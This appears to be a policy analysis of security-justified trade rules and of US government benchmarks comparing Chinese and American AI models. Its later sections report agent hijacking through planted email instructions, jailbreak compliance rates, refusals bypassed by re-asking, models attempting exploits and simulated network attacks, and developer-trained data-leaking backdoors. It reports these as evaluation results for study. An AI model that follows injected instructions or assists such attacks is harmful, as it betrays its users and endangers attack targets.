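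The ruling changed nothing in practice. The US Trade Representative's office (USTR 2022) rejected it the same day, saying that the WTO could not review national security. In January 2023 the US government announced an appeal, but the WTO's appeal body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. According to a study on the website of Japan's trade ministry, METI, the WTO never adopted the ruling, and the case remains suspended. China had already answered the tariffs with duties of its own, and a later panel ruled against those duties, as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts.

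A government could also cite a more serious emergency than a steel glut. A trade law blog post, *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), asks how the case would have gone if the United States had done so. A rule against Chinese network equipment could cite Chinese hacking campaigns and the danger of war over Taiwan, which come much closer to "heightened tension or crisis". The government would then need only a plausible link between the rule and the danger. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* points out that Article XXI covers when countries may act but not how. A panel would therefore not consider whether a milder rule would be enough. It would have to consider this under the TBT Agreement, but it is unsettled whether a country can also use the GATT exception to justify breaching that agreement.

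### China's certification of security products

In August 2007 China notified the WTO that it would require certificates for 13 kinds of security product before they could be sold in China, including firewalls, secure routers and smart-card operating systems. Chinese laboratories would do the testing, often against Chinese standards, and foreign makers feared they would have to reveal source code and encryption designs. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea objected. Many countries required certificates for products their governments bought, but the objectors knew of none that required them for commercial sales of such a wide range of products. In April 2009 China postponed the rule by a year, to May 2010, and limited it to government purchases.

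China had good reasons to want its own tests, given the NSA's role in American certificates. Its demand to inspect source code was not outlandish either, since Huawei began to allow such inspections in Britain the same year the Chinese rule took effect.

The rule also applied to Chinese products, but Chinese companies already knew the national standards and risked less than foreign rivals by showing their code to a Chinese laboratory. A milder rule was possible, because China later adopted one. That retreat addressed the strongest objection and also moved the rule into government purchasing, which the TBT Agreement does not cover.

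A companion regulation from 2007 is harder to defend on testing grounds. It graded computer systems by importance and required the more important ones to use security products from Chinese-controlled companies that owned the core technology. A foreign firewall could pass every test and still be barred from those systems. The regulation also covered systems outside government, in sectors such as banking, so limiting the certificates to government purchases did not open the whole commercial market to foreign products.

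### Ownership rules for cloud services

The European Union has been preparing a common security certificate for cloud services since 2019. France wanted the certificate's highest level to protect customers from foreign law as well as from hackers, as its own scheme, SecNumCloud, already did. Since 2022 this scheme, run by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has required providers to have their headquarters in the EU and to store and process customers' data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may each hold no more than 24% of a provider, and no more than 39% together. Drafts of the European certificate included similar conditions, but a draft of March 2024 dropped them after the Netherlands, several other countries and American companies resisted.

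The French argument concerns the American CLOUD Act of 2018, under which a court can order a company subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Paris. Encryption only partly protects the data, because a cloud service usually has to decrypt data to work on it. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that such an order would never reach French citizens' data, though he said it had not happened. The American Justice Department's ban on non-citizens maintaining its systems rests on a similar concern.

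French companies must meet the same ownership conditions and pass demanding technical checks. But they meet the ownership conditions by being French, whereas Microsoft could do so only by giving up control. The conditions are also an imperfect guide to the legal risk, since a European company with a large American business may receive an American court order too.

The scheme does allow some American technology. In December 2025 S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained the qualification for a service built on Google's cloud software. This suggests the rule is aimed more at who controls the data than at who wrote the software. French providers still benefit, and they benefit more as governments extend the requirement from secret or medical files to ordinary office work. The obvious milder rule would cover only data that a foreign state would really want.

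### Source code for Indian cameras

Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected surveillance cameras have had to submit new models to Indian laboratories before selling them in India. The laboratories may examine the hardware, software and source code, and they check features such as encryption, access controls and protection against tampering. The rule applies to Indian and foreign makers alike, so as written it does well on the first two questions.

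The danger from insecure cameras is also easy to understand. In 2021 a minister told the Indian parliament that a million cameras in government institutions came from Chinese companies, and that their video could end up on servers abroad. An intruder who hijacks a camera can see who enters a building and when, and attackers have used large numbers of poorly secured cameras to knock websites offline.

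The problem was how officials applied the rule. Reuters reported in May 2025 that camera makers had warned of shortages because there were too few laboratories, and that officials had refused a further delay. The Chinese company Xiaomi complained that its application had stalled over a request for more details about two Chinese contractors. It said the laboratory had told it that this extra requirement applied to applications from countries sharing a land border with India. China is the only such neighbour with a large camera industry. If Xiaomi's account is right, an internal guideline that was not in the published requirements had turned a rule about products partly into a rule about origin.

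Delay alone can keep a product off the market, so the TBT Agreement forbids officials from putting foreign applications behind domestic ones. India could have accepted reports from competent foreign laboratories for cameras in shops and homes, and kept its own source code inspections for cameras in government buildings. Indian makers, especially the market leader, CP Plus, stood to gain while Chinese competitors waited. That advantage doesn't make the security requirements wrong, and a camera that passes them is probably safer than the one it replaces.

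### Approved chips and the Micron decision

China has gone further in its own government offices. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" processors, operating systems and databases, and new purchasing rules required government bodies, including county offices, to choose from such products. All 18 processors on the list came from Chinese companies. To be considered, a company had to submit its development documents and code, but the centre also gave great weight to how much of the design, development and production took place in China, a criterion Intel could not meet by making a more secure chip.

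Supporters of the list can point to American export controls, which have cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips at short notice. A government whose computers all use Intel or AMD processors would be in trouble if Washington extended those controls. American agencies gave dependence as a reason for restricting foreign routers, and the reason is just as valid for China. It justifies having Chinese suppliers and reserves of spare parts available, but it does not explain why a county parking permit office needs a Chinese processor. The main beneficiaries are the Chinese chip makers, which get a guaranteed customer while they catch up.

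China's internet regulator opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023. On 21 May it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical findings, so Micron's customers and foreign engineers could not check the claim.

The Chinese regulator may have had evidence against Micron that it could not reveal. Chinese law also lets security reviews consider whether politics might interrupt supplies, a real possibility with an American chip maker. But if that was the reason, the regulator should have said so instead of alleging security problems in Micron's products. The timing suggests retaliation, because Washington had restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and blacklisted YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, that December. Protection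 of home industry is a weaker explanation, at least in the short run, because the suppliers best placed to replace Micron were two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. A security decision can therefore serve a trade conflict without helping home producers much.

### The revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. According to *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026), the proposal grew out of the EU's 2020 guidelines on 5G network security, which recommended restricting high-risk suppliers. In *Data Network as Critical Infrastructure*, Peng discusses these guidelines alongside bans on Chinese equipment or apps in Australia, India and Canada.

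Under the proposal, the Commission or at least three member states could ask for a joint assessment of a supply chain, which would identify the most important equipment and the threats to it. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that once the EU had published a list of high-risk suppliers, phone companies would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' parts from key mobile network equipment. The proposal also let the Commission designate any country outside the EU as a source of risk, though most people took China to be the target. A supplier with ties to a designated country could then count as high-risk, whatever tests of its products showed.

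China complained at a WTO meeting on services in June that the draft was disguised industrial protection, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). In July a spokesperson for a Chinese trade promotion body asked the EU to judge technology by its performance and to drop provisions aimed at particular countries, as Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports. The complaint fairly describes the first question above, but it is awkward coming from China because China's own list of approved processors gives so much weight to domestic production.

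European officials worried about sabotage and espionage through Chinese equipment in transport, energy and telecommunications, where an attack could do great harm. The removal order is limited to key equipment, which makes it milder than the British ban on Huawei. But the proposal also had industrial aims. When Cyprus's deputy digital minister reported progress on it and other digital laws in June, he presented them as strengthening Europe's "competitiveness, and technological sovereignty", according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026). The likely winners in mobile networks are Ericsson and Nokia, both European.

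By the end of November the member states had dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared that China would retaliate against their trade, according to a Politico report cited in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026). They kept the power to ban individual companies and order the removal of their equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's influence. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text before the revision becomes law.

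Judging companies one at a time should produce better evidence, because officials will have to explain what is wrong with each. But it may change little for Huawei, since the sector assessments will still consider risks connected with foreign countries. The governments changed their minds without receiving any new assurance about Chinese equipment. Commercial interests can weaken security rules as well as inspire them, and a country with large exports to China may accept a risk it would otherwise have rejected.

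### Are model weights a good or a service?

All these rules concern things that trade law can classify. A camera is a good, so the GATT and the TBT Agreement protect its maker. A cloud subscription is a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) requires a country to treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally only in sectors where it has promised to do so. DeepSeek's app is probably a service too, because the company's computers answer each request, but the downloaded weights of the same model are harder to classify.

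Model weights resemble a good because they are finished and work without further help from their maker. Anyone can store them, copy them or pass them on. If a Chinese company shipped them on a disk, the disk would certainly be a good, and it seems odd that a country's trade obligations should depend on the method of delivery. But a download doesn't pass through a customs post, and the tariff schedules behind the GATT list physical things. For decades, starting in 1998, WTO members repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, without deciding whether the contents were goods or services.

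Anyone who argues that an AI model is a service must also identify who supplies it. Suppose a German hospital downloads GLM-5.2 from an American website that hosts models free of charge. Z.ai, the Chinese developer, has no contract with the hospital, receives no payment and may never learn of the download. The website provides a hosting service, but it is American. If Germany blocked the download, China would struggle to show that Germany had treated a Chinese service supplier badly.

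A Chinese model's weights may be neither goods nor services, and more like a published scientific paper. A ban on the weights might then escape the equal treatment rules for both, even if the government had tested nothing and only wanted to help a home developer. A ban on companies offering the model through their clouds would be easier to challenge, because it restricts a service that someone sells. China would still have to show that the ban harmed a Chinese supplier, and not only the American cloud company whose product it changed. If the ban covered only government offices, the usual exemptions for public purchasing would probably protect it. No WTO panel has ruled on these points. A government that lost the argument about classification could still invoke the security exception, which is in both the goods and services treaties.

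## Ranking one country's AI models against another's

A government that wanted to justify restricting Chinese models would probably cite test results. CAISI has published such results since September 2025, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its early reports compared scores test by test. Since May 2026 it has also combined the scores into a single ranking and used that to calculate how many months China is behind.

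### The first comparisons

The September 2025 comparison tested DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks (mostly finding and exploiting flaws in software), where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

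CAISI later published the scores on eight of these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in public software projects, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a lead of 12 percentage points, or 22% more tasks. The lead was 30 points on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, and about one point on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam.

The ranking also depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. V3.1 and gpt-oss both have open weights, and V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two cyber tests. That comparison is the useful one for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers, because it cannot run GPT-5 there. GPT-5 is the right standard for an official asking which country's companies are further ahead.

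In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 40.0%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Few people had adopted Kimi a month after its release, when it had been downloaded less than 5% as often as gpt-oss had at the same age.

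### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model, the open-weight V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called the model the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the best publicly released American models. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

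| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
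| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. It was more than 30 points behind on the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), which account for most of its lag.

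### From test results to one score

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

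Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of all 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones.

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 points mean tenfold odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, so the ratio is

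10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. The same difference raises the success rate only to about 99% on a task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, and to about 43% on one that it solves 5% of the time.

Apart from the mathematics test that GPT-5.5 solved completely, no benchmark in the table shows a fourteenfold difference in odds. The odds differ by a factor of about 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2 and only 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging partly explains these smaller differences. If a benchmark consisted of the last two tasks above, V4 Pro would average about 48% and GPT-5.5 about 71%, and the odds computed from those averages would differ by a factor of less than three.

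But averaging may not explain all of it, because the method assumes that a model has one general ability and that every task measures it equally well. The table doesn't fully fit this assumption, since Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro overall, yet V4 Pro did slightly better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Some of these small differences may be due to chance, but a single score still can't show that a model is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking.

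The score therefore depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Mathematics, where V4 Pro was nearly level, counts for a fifth of the score. If every benchmark in the table counted equally, mathematics would count for a third and the gap would probably shrink. ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro did badly, is the only abstract reasoning test in the table and may have counted for as much as a fifth by itself. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody can say which subject matters most, but the published margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, does not account for the choice of weights.

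V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, one of the worst results, is partly an estimate. V4 Pro attempted only some of the tasks, and CAISI used the statistical model to fill in the rest, so this score depends more on the method than the other scores do.

### From a score to a lag in months

The last step is to find when American models first reached the Chinese model's score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models and found that the two lines were roughly eight months apart.

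The number of months that a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the American models were improving at the time. If GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, American models were gaining about 33 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error is a little under a month either way. A different set of benchmarks that raised its score by 100 points would cut the lag by three months, so the choice of tests matters much more than the statistical error.

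Progress was not steady, however. By the end of April GPT-5.5 had reached 1260, a bigger gain in under three months than in the previous six. This jump does not affect the lag CAISI calculates, which depends on when GPT-5, the nearest older American model to V4 Pro, reached 800, and not on how good its successors are. A lag of eight months can therefore go with a small gap in ability or a very large one, and it does not show which country is improving faster. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the evaluation as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground, but CAISI's key findings give only the size of the lag, not whether it was growing.

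Release dates are an uncertain measure too, because companies choose them for commercial and safety reasons. If DeepSeek had held V4 Pro back for two months, its lag would have been ten months with the same weights. American companies also hold models back. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders of computer systems because it was so good at hacking. Comparisons of publicly released models leave out such models, so they can understate the American laboratories' lead.

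### Public and private benchmarks

DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's tests therefore put the model about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Developers prefer to publish results that flatter their products. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results.

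That commitment prevents an evaluator from dropping tests on which the rival did well, but the evaluator can still choose subjects in which it expects the rival to do badly. CAISI knew from its 2025 comparison that DeepSeek was furthest behind in cyber and software engineering, which together make up two-fifths of the combined score. It also had a legitimate reason to include them, since a government agency concerned with security will want to know how well a foreign model can hack. The report mentions no dated public copy of the list that would let outsiders confirm the commitment.

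Private benchmarks are harder to judge. Their answers are kept private so that they don't end up in training data, as the answers to public benchmarks can by accident when developers collect text from the internet. CAISI described two of its nine benchmarks as uncontaminated: its own PortBench and a partly private version of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both, which could suggest that its good results on other benchmarks were due to leaked answers.

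GPT-5.4 mini's scores make this explanation less convincing. It solved 73% of the public SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. If such a drop proved that a developer had trained on the public test, it would implicate OpenAI as well as DeepSeek. PortBench may instead be harder, and so separate strong models from middling ones that match them on easier tasks. V4 Pro's largest deficit was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists as public. Leaked answers may still have helped V4 Pro, but these results do not show it.

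Because PortBench is secret, nobody outside CAISI can check whether it rejects correct solutions or contains programs that happen to suit one company's models. CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark, which would help but would not be enough to rerun it. The tasks are also less secret from American companies than from DeepSeek. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never received the tasks. The weights of the best American models are not public, and CAISI uses those models through cloud services, according to its July report, so the tasks leave its own machines. Nothing suggests that an American company has trained on them, but DeepSeek could reasonably question whether CAISI would be able to tell.

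Critics can more easily check the public part of the evaluation, since anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and repeat seven of the nine tests. They may get different numbers, because scores depend on the instructions, the software that lets a model use tools, and how long it may work. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

An evaluator could disadvantage a foreign model by running it badly. CAISI took some care to avoid this. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model of June 2026, it also used the developer's special prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI gave all models the same budget of tokens, the small pieces of text in which models read and write. This fairly measures ability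 within a fixed amount of work, but a customer is more likely to have a budget in dollars, which would let a cheaper model work longer or try again.

### What the models cost to use

In its 2025 comparison, NIST concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on a single American model, unnamed in its announcement, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. That result shows that a customer could find a cheaper American alternative, but not that DeepSeek was expensive in general, since other American models might have cost far more.

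For V4 Pro, CAISI again used one American model for comparison but explained its choice. It removed models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time the Chinese model was usually cheaper. It cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

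The range is so wide partly because the two companies charge differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input its service had recently processed and stored, and $3.48 for output. OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 mini were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. A task with 10,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost about 2.1 cents with DeepSeek and 1.2 with OpenAI. An agent that rereads the same files might use a million stored tokens, 20,000 new ones and 20,000 of output, which would cost about 12 cents with DeepSeek and 18 with OpenAI. The models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

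CAISI's cost comparison has two other limits. It covered only tasks that both models solved, although customers also pay for failed attempts. It also excluded models with higher prices per token. DeepSeek would probably have looked cheapest against those more expensive American models, but some of them might have used fewer tokens, so including them could have favoured either side. Still, the result shows that CAISI was willing to publish a finding in DeepSeek's favour, seven months after announcing the opposite about an earlier model.

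### Other estimates and later assessments

Some commercial estimates of the gap sound much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%.

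These percentages can be consistent with a lag of many months. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on GPQA-Diamond and by three on two of the mathematics tests, in the same evaluation that put it eight months behind. When the best models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores can't differ much. An index with many easy tests will therefore show a small percentage gap, and that gap will shrink every year even if the lag in months stays the same. A customer with ordinary tasks may be right to care only about the percentage gap, but someone with very hard tasks will notice the lag.

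Estimates in months are closer to CAISI's, though most cover only cyber tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the later GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on the research institute Epoch AI's own cyber index. Because Epoch AI is not a government body, its result is useful support for a lag of roughly half a year. Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they bear on the comparison between China and the United States only because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

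CAISI's own estimate of the lag also fell, from eight months to six. In July 2026 it found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2 came out. But CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added a new hacking test, ExploitBench. On seven of the eight benchmarks used for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the two models scored within about two points of each other. The shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that Chinese models were catching up. To measure a trend, CAISI would have to rescore the older models on each new set of tests and publish the revised lags beside the old ones.

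CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 remains its most recent general ranking, because its assessments since then have covered only cyber capabilities. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had to estimate the model's overall cyber score from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was larger than for other models. The latest assessment on NIST's list in early December was of GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI published it on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

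## Testing a rival's models for security weaknesses

CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models also cover security, which involves three properties. Suppose a company lets a model handle its email. An outsider may send a message with hidden instructions, which a model that resists hijacking will ignore. An employee may ask for help breaking into a competitor's network, which a model with good safeguards will refuse. The developer may also have trained the model to leak certain customers' messages, and neither resistance to hijacking nor refusal of harmful requests will prevent that. These threats come from different people, so a model can do well against one and badly against another.

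### Resistance to hijacking

In the September 2025 comparison, agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. NIST reported that hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details, all in a simulated environment. Its announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, which could be 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The difference would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

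The July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 explains its method more fully. CAISI gave each agent a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted attacks in them. The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each model and task on one set of scenarios, then tested it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

That is a good result against published attacks, which any developer can train its model to resist, but it is weaker evidence about new ones, as CAISI and UK AISI had found when they designed attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI therefore also used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, though it covered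 only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions.

GLM-5.2 also did better than other Chinese models in the same report, so a buyer learns little from a general statement about how secure "Chinese models" are. Security also varied between models in the public competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant.

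Attacks that worked on resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An evaluator who develops attacks against a weak Chinese model and reuses them on a more resistant American one will make the American model look safer than it is. Searching for new attacks against each model, as CAISI's program did, avoids this problem.

### Refusing harmful requests

The difference in safeguards was even clearer in the 2025 comparison. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Minor changes to the test would hardly close a gap that large, although a different jailbreak might have changed both figures.

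GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI gave it. It still refused most of them when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, even though each could run to 300 turns.

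The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 reacts more to malicious wording than to the task itself. Refusing all requests to build exploits would also hinder defenders, who use them to find out which flaws need urgent repair. A developer can try to tell attackers from defenders by checking who its users are, but only if users must get access through the developer.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a detailed answer full of mistakes counted against a model as much as one that would help someone do harm.

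The importance of a missing refusal also depends on what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI reported in July 2026 that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out other offensive cyber operations. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses once somebody had given it initial access.

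Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more dangerous than GLM-5.2. It reached the most advanced stage in eight of the same 41 tasks when Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.2 had not reached that stage in any task, and Claude Opus 4.8 had in one. The institute warned that it had tested the browser component without the protections that surround it in a real browser. The flaws were also public, so the model might have learned about them in training. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in separate tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

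Z.ai had promised to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights and to reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, according to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. The GLM-5.3 figures are easier to check than the Claude figures because anyone with suitable computers can run GLM-5.3's weights.

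Z.ai can verify the users of its own service but not people who run downloaded weights. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, safeguards barely hindered the institute's own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### Chinese weights and American services

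CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 compared models in different states:

| | Chinese open-weight models | American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Where they ran | CAISI's own servers | Cloud services |
| Capability tests | No added filters | Service's filters off |
| Hijacking and safeguard tests | No added filters | Service's filters on |

CAISI left the refusals that developers had trained into the models in place throughout.

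Each choice is reasonable by itself. Testers need to switch filters off to measure a model's full hacking ability, because filters can block the test tasks, and they need to leave filters on to measure how well the public is protected. But a reader who combines the results will wrongly imagine that the public can buy an American product that hacks as well as the unfiltered version and refuses as reliably as the filtered one.

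The results for GLM-5.2 apply to a company that installs the weights without adding any protections. They may not apply to Z.ai's own service, or to a cloud company that puts its own filter in front of the model. CAISI warned that tests through the developers' services could give different results, especially on security. A company choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American service should therefore test the whole system with the protections it plans to use.

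Testing the bare weights makes more sense for judging misuse, because a criminal will choose whichever version is easiest to abuse. For this purpose, a developer cannot reasonably object that it offers a better protected service elsewhere. The test was even lenient, since CAISI did not try versions modified to remove refusals.

Neither comparison shows whether Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, because the Chinese models were open and the main American ones were closed. An American open-weight model would be a better reference. The 2025 report did include one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives no separate security results for it. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, therefore overstated his complaint in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Meta's Llama.

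Hartford also wrote that gpt-oss was very easy to jailbreak. The announcement does not list the American models included in the 8% average. If it was a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests (4 × 8%, if the other three refused everything), far below R1-0528's 94%. If CAISI left gpt-oss out, the figure does not measure open American models. CAISI could settle this by publishing each model's score.

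The July tests also did not cover data sent to China. CAISI never used Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, so it could not see what they store or who can read it. Investigating that would require examining the apps, their network traffic, the companies' practices and Chinese law.

Hartford accused NIST of deliberately blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app and its downloaded weights. He gave no evidence that NIST did this on purpose, but its announcement did place warnings about risks to consumers and national security next to the statement that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

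The testers' software can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on the exploit tasks, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. After the institute changed three settings for handling the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 was about 8.70. CAISI's was about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task.

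The Japanese testers had expected GLM-5.3 to do better than its predecessor, so when the first result didn't show this, they looked for an error. They might not have looked if the error had produced the result they expected. They also concluded, more generally, that failing to observe an ability in an open-weight model does not prove that the model lacks it.

### Why hidden behaviour is hard to find

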